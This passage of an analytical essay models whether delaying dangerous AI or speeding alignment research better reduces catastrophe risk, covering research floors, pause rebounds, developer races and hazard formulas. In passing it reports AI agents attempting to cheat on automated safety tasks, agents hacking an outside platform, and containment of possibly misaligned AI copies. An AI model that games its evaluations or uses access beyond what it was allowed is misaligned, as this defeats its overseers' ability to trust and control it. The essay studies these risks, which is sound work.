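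Linch's objection is the stronger one. The 30,000 figure affects m, which the formula takes as given, though Emrik is right that the figure does not appear in the formula. Suppose capability work divides freely among 30,000 people and dangerous AI is due in year 10. Persuading one of them to leave today would delay it by 10/29,999 of a year, or about three hours. About 100 people would have to leave today to match the 12 days that one more alignment researcher would provide. If they left evenly over the decade instead, each would remove only five years of work on average, so about 200 would have to leave.

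Persuading individuals is the least promising way to buy time, though. An evaluation that led every leading laboratory to pause for a month would give 300 alignment researchers 25 extra person-years, enough to make up for ten people spending two and a half years developing the evaluation. The number of engineers at those laboratories would matter much less than the number of decisions needed to stop them. Emrik made a similar point, that policies affecting the whole industry achieve more when the industry is larger. Linch's hundredfold penalty therefore applies fully to changing minds one at a time, but perhaps hardly at all to a rule that binds every developer. Getting such a rule still takes effort, and a larger industry can lobby harder against it.

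Automation widens this difference. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that, once AI systems do all AI research, efficiency gains at their current pace would make the automated workforce 100 times larger. One engineer's resignation would then have almost no effect, whereas a limit on chips would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

Capability research also depends on more than headcount. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies with different numbers of researchers, amounts of time and compute. Anyone who expects a company with fewer people and less time, but the same compute, to make much less progress should also expect a large number of automated researchers to make much more. But if progress depends heavily on compute, each departure delays dangerous AI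 by less than the three hours above.

### Work that cannot be hurried

All of this treats every person-year as equal, no matter who does the work or when. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this misses the main difficulty. In a toy model from 2022, he supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four chunks of 25 consecutive years, and each chunk takes at least 25 years however many people work on it.

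If AGI is 26 years away, the long chunks, which need 25 years, can be finished with one year to spare. Suppose a research project would complete all 900 parallel person-years at once but bring AGI two years closer. The long chunks would no longer be finished in time, because only 24 years would remain, even though the 180 people would gain 900 person-years and lose only 360.

Soares uses the model to argue against researchers who justify advancing capabilities by the alignment progress that results. The model also implies that no number of new researchers would save the 24-year world. A one-year delay or a one-year head start on the long chunks would save it, so the equality still holds, but extra researchers can't produce that head start.

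Such long chunks are expected because new theories often need new concepts. Soares doubts that a large team could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without somebody thinking alone for years. Sometimes a field has to raise a generation of students on a flawed framework before anyone can see past it. Soares called even 25 years optimistic for repeating that process several times.

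### A formula with a floor

A simple formula shows how much a floor like this changes the value of hiring. Let a be the years of work that have to happen in sequence, b the person-years that people can divide among themselves, and p the number of researchers. If the work in sequence comes first or last and everyone shares the rest, then

S = a + b/p.

If a = 6 and b = 600, alignment takes 6 + 600/100 = 12 years with 100 people and 9 years with 200. It can't take less than 6 years, however many people work on it. The last column of the table shows how many more people it takes to bring alignment forward by one year.

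| Researchers | Alignment date | Extra researchers for a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | year 12 | 20 |
| 150 | year 10 | 50 |
| 200 | year 9 | 100 |
| 300 | year 8 | 300 |
| 600 | year 7 | no number is enough |

In this example, gaining a year takes from 20 to infinitely many extra researchers, because each year takes more people than the last.

If dangerous AI is due in year 10 and 100 people are working on alignment, they will finish two years too late. Hiring 50 more people closes the gap, and so does a two-year delay. If dangerous AI is due in year 5, no amount of hiring is enough, and only a delay can give alignment time to finish. More researchers would still shorten the delay needed, from seven years with 100 people to two years with 600, but it can never be shorter than one year.

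The floor also changes Emrik's break-even condition. One extra researcher can only speed up the part that people share, which takes n − a of the n years, so buying time is better if

m × p > n − a.

With 100 researchers and 12 years left, the original condition requires a delay of 44 days and this one requires 22. As more people join, the shared part shrinks and the threshold falls towards zero. In Soares's model, where the long chunks determine the date, even a tiny expected delay is worth more than another researcher.

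Economists usually model crowding in research without a minimum time for a project, so enough researchers could finish any project almost immediately. In one calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 3/4. Doubling the researchers then makes progress 1.68 times as fast, which would cut a 12-year project to 7.1 years. With 300 researchers, the break-even delay falls from 1.2 days a year to 0.9.

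Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Two teams that write the same paper also produce no more than one team would. The formula with a floor therefore seems a better guide when a field hires very quickly, though the power rule may describe modest growth well enough.

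### When researchers work separately

Another reason Soares doubts that hiring saves much time is that new people with the vision to lead alignment research tend to start a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. Quadrupling the number of leaders therefore does not quarter the time. If every direction would take exactly 30 years to succeed, adding leaders would save no time.

Directions surely differ in length, as Soares grants, so adding leaders helps a little. Suppose each direction takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and the first to succeed solves the problem for everyone. With N independent leaders, the expected time until the first success is 10 + 40/(N + 1) years. One leader takes 30 years on average, three take 20, seven take 15 and 39 take 11. This has almost the same form as a + b/p, with a floor of 10 years, even though the leaders share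 no work. A field can therefore have a floor because its problems must be solved in sequence or because its researchers pursue separate directions that each take some minimum time.

### Does alignment work really have a high floor?

Several readers disputed Soares's picture. One pointed out that all the examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide, and that countries at war have sped up engineering enormously by adding people. Another answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that once somebody does, many engineers could help in parallel. In the formula, they disagree about whether most of the work that a represents is already done. People who expect today's training methods to be enough, with improvements, should set a low and expect hiring to work, while those who think the field still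 lacks its basic concepts should set it high.

Another reader objected that favouring work that must be done in sequence over work that people can share assumes a perfect manager allocating everyone's hours. Institutions fail, and researchers may need the results of the shared work before they know which long project to start. These problems weaken the advice to concentrate on slow theoretical work, but they also mean that one person could sometimes save years. Suppose nobody would otherwise begin one of the 25-year chunks for three years. If the other chunks are already far enough along, one person who starts it today brings alignment forward by three years, far more than the average contribution that Emrik's formula relies on.

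Capability research has a floor as well, and people have long disputed how the two floors compare. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013) that people can build unsafe AI from many separate pieces, while safe AI depends more on insights that build on each other. Slower economic growth would then be good. Suppose alignment and dangerous AI are both due in year 12, with a = 6 and 100 researchers on alignment, while capability work divides perfectly. If growth doubles the number of people on each side, alignment arrives in year 9 and dangerous AI in year 6. If a long slump halves both numbers, alignment arrives in year 18 and dangerous AI in year 24.

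*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that growth without a rising population makes each person more productive instead of adding people. Researchers who spend less time on chores get more done before a successor has to start from scratch. This helps most with work that must be done in sequence. If every researcher in the example became twice as fast, both dates would move to year 6 and the tie would remain. Yudkowsky's argument and this reply both hold, but for different kinds of growth. A commenter also questioned the premise, arguing that chip research already has so much money that extra people there may achieve little, while safety research had hardly any. Capability work could therefore be closer to its floor.

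AI systems that do research could change both terms of the formula. More copies of a system, like more people, shorten only the work that can be shared, but a system that thinks faster also shortens the work that must be done in sequence. If dangerous AI is due in year 5 and 600 people would take seven years to solve alignment, making them all 40% faster would bring alignment forward to year 5, which no number of extra people could do.

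Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share knowledge and records of experiments without years of training. But only a finite number can usefully work together at any given time. Some computations in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making each one shorter. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping. We would learn more from such tests about engineering than about the conceptual work that worries Soares. Hardly anyone has studied the question, and the values of a and b in the example are invented.

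### The same year by different means

A year may be hard or impossible to gain on either side, since hiring more researchers can stop shortening alignment work past some point, and competition between companies can limit delay. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful developers. The example with 600 researchers and dangerous AI due in year 5 needs two years of delay. If only the leaders slowed down, a lead of exactly six months would cover a quarter of that.

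Gaining the other year and a half would require almost every developer to slow down. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement on this problem. Its backers include staff at Google and OpenAI and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It warns that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition puts intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

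## What if a policy moves both dates, or moves one by less than planned?

A pause on dangerous AI can also delay alignment research, and alignment research can also bring dangerous AI closer. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objected to treating such limits as all or nothing, as when people call a rule worthless because it would miss some dangerous projects, or act as if a pause gained no time because it can't last forever. A deadline model lets us work out how much time a policy still gains after its side effects.

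Suppose a policy puts dangerous AI back by d years and also puts alignment back by a fraction k of that time. Catastrophe then requires S + kd > C + d, or

G > (1 − k)d.

Suppose instead that a research programme brings alignment forward by d years and also brings dangerous AI forward by a fraction j of that time. Catastrophe then requires S − d > C − jd, or

G > (1 − j)d.

Each policy cuts risk as much as a clean shift of the reduced length. If k is 0.4 and j is 0.2, a one-year delay has the effect of a clean 0.6-year shift, and a one-year head start has the effect of a clean 0.8-year shift. In the bell-curve example, where the risk starts at 65.5%, the delay lowers it to 61.0% and the head start lowers it to 59.5%. A clean one-year shift on either side would lower it to 57.9%. Matching that would take a 20-month delay or a 15-month head start.

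These fractions can be below 0 or above 1. If a pause made safety teams break up, alignment could be delayed more than dangerous AI was, and k would be above 1. If a pause freed chips and people for safety work, alignment would arrive sooner and k would be negative.

The fractions are separate from the correlation between the two dates, so k can be 0 even if the dates are strongly correlated. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.9, a clean year cuts risk by 15.5 points, while a year of delay with k at 0.4 cuts it by 8.5 points.

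### How far does a pause hold back safety research?

*Against racing to AGI* opposes racing, but it gives the best argument for a large k, which is that alignment progress may depend mostly on AI progress. Safety researchers need strong systems to study, because results from weak ones may not apply to strong ones. Strong systems can also do safety research.

A pause stops being useful once alignment researchers need stronger models to make progress. Suppose they have one year of useful work left on existing models and need newer ones for everything else. A one-year pause then doesn't delay alignment, so k is 0. A two-year pause leaves them idle for one year (k = 0.5), and a four-year pause leaves them idle for three (k = 0.75). Pausing for longer than a year therefore gains no more than pausing for one year.

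OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. Limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests. Studying older models, which gave up sooner, would probably not have exposed those failures. But OpenAI needed only one such model to find them, so a pause in AI development that began just after the model arrived would have left researchers with new problems to work on.

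The timing of a pause matters even more when AI does research. Suppose that by the time alignment is solved, AI tools will make safety research five times as fast as it is today. A year's pause now, with the tools frozen, adds a year of work at today's speed, which researchers would have done in a fifth of a year at the final speed. The pause therefore delays dangerous AI by a year and alignment by 0.8 years, for a net gain of about ten weeks. If the pause comes when safety research already runs at 80% of its final speed, k falls to 0.2, so alignment is delayed by only 0.2 years and the net gain is nearly ten months.

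Nobody knows how much AI will speed up safety research, but some people expect a large speedup. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed.

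The companies' current figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The 3.1 figure covers all research at the company, so it doesn't show how much of the agents' work went to safety.

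### What current models can do during a pause

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* offers better evidence on safety work. Anthropic asked its model Claude to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time, by repeatedly searching the literature, proposing training methods and testing them. On deception in a small model, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one. Six experienced researchers who proposed methods under the same rules closed 20%, but the comparison favours Claude because they could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on.

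In another test, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap after 60 hours and more than 50 attempts. The released version of Opus, trained with Anthropic's usual procedure, closes 72%. If a weaker model can do this for a stronger one, a developer that stopped training new models could still use its existing ones for safety research, which suggests a smaller k.

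This result calls for caution because Claude worked on failures that benchmarks already measure, and Anthropic did not test whether the fixes survive a lot of further training. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. In an earlier experiment, described in The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the stronger model's lost performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the results vanished in production. None of these experiments involved the slow conceptual work that worries Soares, and if that work sets the alignment date, AI help with benchmarks hardly changes k in either direction.

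What happens to the staff and chips matters as much as what the models can do. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its newest models for two weeks after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the computing in reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to testing safety and security fixes. Some of this was ordinary security engineering rather than alignment research, but it shows that a developer can move resources towards safety within days.

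Carlsmith wants any regime of restraint to allow alignment research on real systems, including research by AI, because he considers it the key purpose of the time gained. People who are more pessimistic about current methods would rather forbid such research during a pause, in case it leads to capability breakthroughs, and spend the time improving human abilities. That would protect the capability date, but k would stay close to 1 until the improved researchers get to work.

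Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the companies that rely most on AI for their research, and both still see a use for slowing down. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic says the option of a pause would help alignment research keep up. That makes sense only if k is well below 1. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for a voluntary slowdown.

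### Which kind of research will AI speed up first?

The case for waiting until AI tools improve assumes that they will help safety research soon enough. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast from 2030 and safety research ten times as fast from 2032. Between 2030 and 2032, capability research would make as much progress as it would have made in twenty years at the old speed, while safety research would make only two years' worth. If safety research sped up first instead, it would gain eighteen more years' worth of progress than capability research over the same period.

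One forecaster tried to predict which areas of AI research will speed up first by scoring five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including clear feedback, short tasks and freedom from compute bottlenecks. Capability areas averaged 6.45 and safety areas 5.21, so the forecaster expects most capability areas to get a tenfold speed-up first. Software that turns models into agents scored highest, at 7.35, because its results are easy to check, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. But the two groups overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities, a safety area, scored 5.93, higher than the 5.37 for improving the first stage of training, a capability area that needs enormous amounts of compute.

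The forecaster spent about a week on this and warned that the result depends on the weights. The two heaviest factors have opposite effects, since capability research has clearer feedback and safety research needs less compute. The compute factor's weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.5 to reverse the result on its own, so the conclusion holds under moderate disagreement about the weights.

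A commenter on the forecast objected that capability researchers will soon need weeks to test whether a new AI system is better, because existing systems will already do most week-long tasks. Many safety questions will still be testable in minutes or hours, so the commenter saw a significant chance that alignment would keep pace. The forecaster still thought clear feedback would favour capability research. Developers can influence which field benefits first, for example by letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before capability researchers get it.

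### Does safety research bring dangerous AI closer?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the company Conjecture, criticizes people who deliberately advance AI to help safety. These people argue that others would soon make the same advances anyway, and that it is better to bring out the hidden abilities of existing systems (the "overhang") now than to be surprised by them later. Conjecture replies that finding hidden abilities and creating new ones are the same activity. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. A small circle around the game *AI Dungeon* knew about this technique for years before it spread, and Conjecture thinks the delay slowed AI progress drastically.

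A critic answered that the technique became popular about when models became good enough to use it, so almost nothing was lost by the delay. The two sides also disagreed about who is biased. Conjecture argues that capability research brings money and prestige, so there will be plenty of arguments for doing it, and they deserve extra suspicion. Another critic, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, thought that alignment researchers feel more pressure from their peers to avoid such work.

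Most of this concerns deliberate acceleration. A project that brings dangerous AI six months closer reduces risk only if it brings alignment more than six months closer. Ordinary safety research speeds up capabilities only by accident. The commenter who compared a month of faster capabilities with a month of faster safety research also estimated how much it does so.

Safety researchers are perhaps 1 to 10% of all AI researchers, and their work speeds up capabilities about a tenth as much as it would if they worked on capabilities directly. A month of work by all of them therefore brings dangerous AI closer by 0.001 to 0.01 months. The commenter thought that month would also provide only a tenth of a month's progress on everything needed for safety. Dividing the 0.001 to 0.01 months by that tenth gives a j of 0.01 to 0.1. If, as guessed, capability research accounts for less than 30% of what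 brings dangerous AI closer, j falls below 0.003 to 0.03.

The result depends heavily on how much safety research speeds up capabilities. The commenter noted that many people in the safety community think it does so as much as direct capability research, and that some think the best alignment work does so ten times as much. Without the 30% correction, j would then be 0.1 to 1, or 1 to 10. At the top of that range, the field's work would make things worse. Conjecture's caution is therefore reasonable for a project likely to produce a better general training method. It is a poor guide for the whole field, because avoiding every risky topic also does damage. The commenter guessed that giving up 30% of possible safety topics would do two to four times as much damage as shrinking the field by 30%, since the remaining topics would become crowded. With j at 0.03, the field would be giving up a large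 part of its head start to save about 3% of it.

### Why a twelve-month pause may not delay AI by twelve months

A pause on training does not stop factories from making chips or people from having ideas, and developers can use the new chips and ideas when the pause ends. Because of this rebound, a one-year pause may delay dangerous AI by less than a year.

Christiano's argument that a year of faster progress now brings dangerous AI only half a year closer also works in reverse. If half of a year's normal progress accumulates during a 12-month pause, dangerous AI arrives six months late. Suppose that safety research runs at 90% of its normal speed in the meantime and so loses 1.2 months. The net gain is then 4.8 months. In general,

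net gain = length of the pause × (r − u),

where r is the speed of safety research during the pause, as a share of normal, and u is the share of normal capability progress that accumulates. A pause therefore does harm if capability progress accumulates faster than safety research continues.

The share that accumulates depends on when the pause happens. Suppose a laboratory's compute doubles every six months and its research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example based on Gan's model. The laboratory stops all capability research for 12 months, then uses all its new chips.

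| Time left until dangerous AI when the pause starts | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.6 months |
| 6 months | 9.3 months |
| 18 months | 5.2 months |
| 3 years | 2.0 months |

After the pause, the laboratory has four times as many chips and works twice as fast. That saves little time if little research remains, but with three years of research left, the laboratory can make up a lot of the lost time. This rebound can never shorten the delay by more than the time that was left when the pause began. A five-year pause that begins with 18 months left still delays dangerous AI by 43 months. A developer can avoid the rebound by limiting its speed after the pause, as Gan's laboratory does when it resumes with an eighth of its compute.

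Kokotajlo worries about a sudden rebound after an international deal breaks down, when the world might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when the deal began. Under the square-root rule, research would then go 3 to 10 times as fast, and the last 18 months of work would take two to six months. He suggests making the new compute easy to remove. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or each could build them in third countries, such as Mongolia for the United States and Canada for China, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

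Compute can also move to other models during a pause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose and offset about 85% of the fall. If the other work brought dangerous AI closer at the same rate per chip, the net reduction in effort was only about 15% of the apparent one. OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute after a restriction frees it. That compute would lower k if it went to safety research, but would shorten the delay if it went to other capability research.

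### The earliest developer sets the date

Several developers are working towards dangerous AI, and C is the date on which the first of them builds it. Suppose the leader would build it in month 24 and its closest rival in month 32. If only the leader delays by 12 months, the rival builds it first, and C is only eight months later. If the rival responds by speeding up and builds it in month 29, C is only five months later.

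C moves by the full 12 months if the rival is delayed by only four, because both would then arrive in month 36. The rival might be delayed that much without any agreement if its progress depends on the leader's. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. A third of the leader's 12-month delay passing to the rival in this way would be enough.

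Whether a rival speeds up or slows down depends on what it wants. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the racers' view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show how a country's best choice could depend on what it expects its rival to do. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the country expects its rival to rush, but if it expects its rival to wait, rushing would raise its own risk by 40 percentage points. A rival might therefore slow down in response to a pause it can observe and trust, but speed up if it doubts the pause.

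A long delay by a careful leader can make things worse. Suppose each developer keeps its safety methods secret, and the first dangerous system decides the outcome, because a safe one would protect everyone from later ones. The leader would build its system in month 24 and have a working safety method in month 30. The rival would build in month 32 and have its method in month 40. With no delay, the leader builds six months too early. If it delays by seven months, it builds in month 31, after its method is ready and before the rival builds. If it delays by 12 months, the rival builds first, eight months before the rival's method is ready. Finishing the leader's safety method 12 months earlier avoids this problem, because the leader still builds first, in month 24.

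This is an example of the limit on burning a lead. Carlsmith points out that a developer that drops out of the race leaves the others to create the same risk, though it can help by publishing safety research. Grace lists a related objection to slowing AI, made in 2022, that campaigns would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies and let the reckless ones reach dangerous AI first.

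### Safety methods have to reach every developer

A safe leader may not be able to protect the world from an unsafe rival, in which case every developer needs a safety method in time. In the example, the leader's method is six months late and the rival's is eight months late. An eight-month head start for the leader alone gets its method ready in time but leaves the rival eight months late. If the leader instead shares its method with the rival in month 30, the rival has it two months early, but the leader is still six months late.

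An eight-month delay for both developers closes both gaps, and so does an eight-month head start on alignment for both. If every developer's capability date comes d years later, or every developer's alignment date comes d years earlier, each gap shrinks by d and the developers arrive in the same order. The two policies therefore cut risk equally again, whether catastrophe depends on the first developer or on all of them.

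Helping every developer equally means sharing methods, which companies are reluctant to do. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports a proposal to let everyone see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and run the same experiments. Outsiders could then discover dangerous practices that nobody had thought to ask about, and good safety methods would spread immediately. But companies would lose most of their valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead.

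Carlsmith thinks the lead makes an international regime difficult. To let a developer continue after a pause, inspectors must judge whether its next system is safe, and that may require seeing its most sensitive methods. If some inspectors work for a rival government, those methods could end up in a secret project. A regulator within one country has less of this problem, so Carlsmith is much more hopeful about slowing all the companies in one country equally than about slowing all countries equally.

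### A verified slowdown for everyone

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed Plan A, which tries to solve these problems together. In this detailed scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). All developers' capability dates would move back together.

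The plan also tries to keep k low. AI would advance to about the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then pause while billions of copies did alignment research in data centres built to contain them even if they were misaligned. The pause would come when AI tools were very strong, which is when a year of delay gains the most. The copies would still need to do honest work, and Astral Codex Ten says much of the early research would go into making them trustworthy enough to rely on.

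Neither country could find all the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of them, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Carlsmith's figures suggest that catching up with a paused leader, which is an easier goal, would take less time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1.5% in about four. Plan A would also slow the discovery of more efficient methods, so catching up would take longer. Still, the gap between four years and ten shows how much the plan depends on slowing that discovery as well as restricting chips.

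One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan expected researchers to find a method so efficient that it would need only modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on publishing advances in AI, which is nearly the opposite of total transparency. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader thought that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute, in which case controlling chips would slow that progress too. A commenter who had worked on the project for months suggested heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting research continue slowly, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also reduce the rebound, because fewer chips would be waiting if the deal collapsed.

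Astral Codex Ten cites the collapse of past deals as a reason to finish within a decade or two. It notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

Plan A's supporters give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. In the bell-curve example, where the risk starts at 65.5%, a 5 to 20% chance of lowering it to 15% cuts the risk by 2.5 to 10 points on average. Gaining a year on either side for certain, without moving the other date, cuts it by 7.6 points.

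## What if danger builds up over time instead of arriving on one date?

In a deadline model, nothing can go wrong before dangerous AI arrives, and the outcome is settled when it does. But the danger may build up gradually. An AI system that companies already use could cause a catastrophe this month or next, and a pandemic or nuclear war could strike while everyone waits for alignment. Each extra month of waiting then carries its own risk, which delaying dangerous AI adds and speeding up alignment does not.

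The natural measure is the hazard, here the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11.3%. In general, a cumulative hazard of H gives

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H).

A deadline model is the extreme case in which all the hazard falls on a single day.

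### Risk per month and risk per advance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it grows with time. For example, people living on a single planet risk an asteroid strike every year, and a century of this is about a hundred times as dangerous as a year. A step risk comes from a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and does not grow with the time spent waiting beforehand.

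Suppose a company uses a model that has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and plans to build a stronger one that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it exists. Another year of safety work would cut that 20% to 14%. If researchers gain the year as a head start, the company builds on schedule and the risk is 14%. If they gain it through a delay, the company uses its existing model for twelve more months, which carries a 5.8% risk. The total risk is then 1 − 0.942 × 0.86 = 19.0%, only slightly below the 20% risk of building without the extra year. If the existing model's risk were 1% a month, the total would be 23.8%, so the delay would increase the risk.

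If the existing model were harmless, both policies would leave a risk of 14%. A delay and a head start of the same length therefore reduce step risk equally, but not state risk, because harm from state risk doesn't depend on the gap alone.

### Dangers that continue while AI waits

Some state risks have nothing to do with AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* by Stephen McAleese compares them with the value of extra alignment research. McAleese estimates that each extra year of research cuts existential risk by about one percentage point, starting from a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The figures for state risks come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear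 war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together these add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 1/300 of the reduction from a year of research. On those figures, McAleese wrote, people could put off superintelligence for 1,000 years without much accumulated state risk.

Risks from other new technologies reduce the benefit of delaying AI. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for a group of other risks. Together they come to about 8%, or about 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly over the century. A year's delay would then cut risk by about 0.92 points and a year's head start on alignment by one point, so the benefits differ by less than a tenth.

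McAleese argued that such estimates only need to be right to within a factor of ten, because existential risks differ in size by far more than that. This is good enough for asteroids and nuclear war, where the margin is 300, but barely good enough for new technologies, where it is about 12. McAleese guessed that alignment research would make roughly steady progress, but noted that if its returns diminish, another year of waiting would at some point add more risk than it removed. The order of arrival also matters, because an aligned superintelligence could help people handle synthetic biology or nanotechnology. If AI comes first, they face one dangerous transition instead of several. Delaying AI would lose that help unless governments slowed the other technologies too, a policy that Bostrom calls differential technological development.

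The simulation that built on Kran's post includes these dangers alongside AI. It starts from a model by Carlsmith in which an AI catastrophe requires six events in turn, and the risk is the product of their probabilities, regardless of timing. In 2022 the modeller surveyed people who follow AI risk, put their answers into Carlsmith's structure and got a 9.8% risk of a catastrophe from AI outside human control. The modeller then gave each event a date as well as a probability, and ran the simulation thousands of times to see which came first, out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as an asteroid, a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian regime.

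The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for alignment was 2060. If only the medians are used, alignment always comes a few years too late. When the dates could vary, alignment sometimes came first, and the risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. (The write-up once calls this an increase of about 30%, but by its own numbers it is a fall of about a third.) Part of the fall is not reassuring, because it comes from runs in which another disaster struck first.

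In one simulation, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. The modeller estimated, with little confidence, that each year of delay raised the chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of McAleese's figure. A totalitarian regime can take over at any time in this simulation, so delaying AI also gives such a regime more years to do so. An equal head start for alignment would mean it was solved before AI was invented in the same cases, without adding those years.

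### A formula for danger from AI itself

McAleese counted AI as a pure step risk. Gan adds the possibility that AI models already in use are a state risk too. In Gan's model of an AI laboratory,

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−K).

The state risk is the monthly chance that a model of a given capability escapes human control while people use it, before safety knowledge reduces that chance. The step risk is the danger per unit of capability gained, which arises because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. Speed is the rate at which capability rises. K is the stock of safety knowledge, and each 0.69 added to K halves the hazard at every later capability level.

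In this formula, slowing down doesn't change the total step risk before accounting for safety knowledge, because the laboratory still makes the same advances. It adds state risk, because the laboratory spends more months at each capability level. But it also gives safety knowledge, K, more time to grow before the laboratory reaches each level, which reduces both risks.

The worked example uses judgments by the AI Futures Project. It gives the "takeoff", the 18 months from automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts, a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The AI Futures Project also judged that the chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its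 usual 5% of compute, and solves for the research productivity that would produce the 40%. At that productivity, K grows by 0.086 a month, so a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

The model isn't evidence that pauses work, because Gan chose its central number so that a pause would work. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan also had to choose how to distribute the danger, and put half of the full-speed hazard into state risk and three quarters of it into the last three months. The model can still show how the value of a pause changes with its date and with what the laboratory does during it.

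Gan also cites estimates lower than 75%. The forecasting group Samotsvety puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10%. Scaling every hazard down by the same factor would not change the date at which pausing stops being worthwhile, because the benefits and harms of a pause would shrink in proportion.

### What a month of waiting costs

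Let m be the safety knowledge researchers add in a month, and let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead (no longer the stock of safety work). Let w be the hazard of standing still, meaning the state risk of the current model given the knowledge gained so far.

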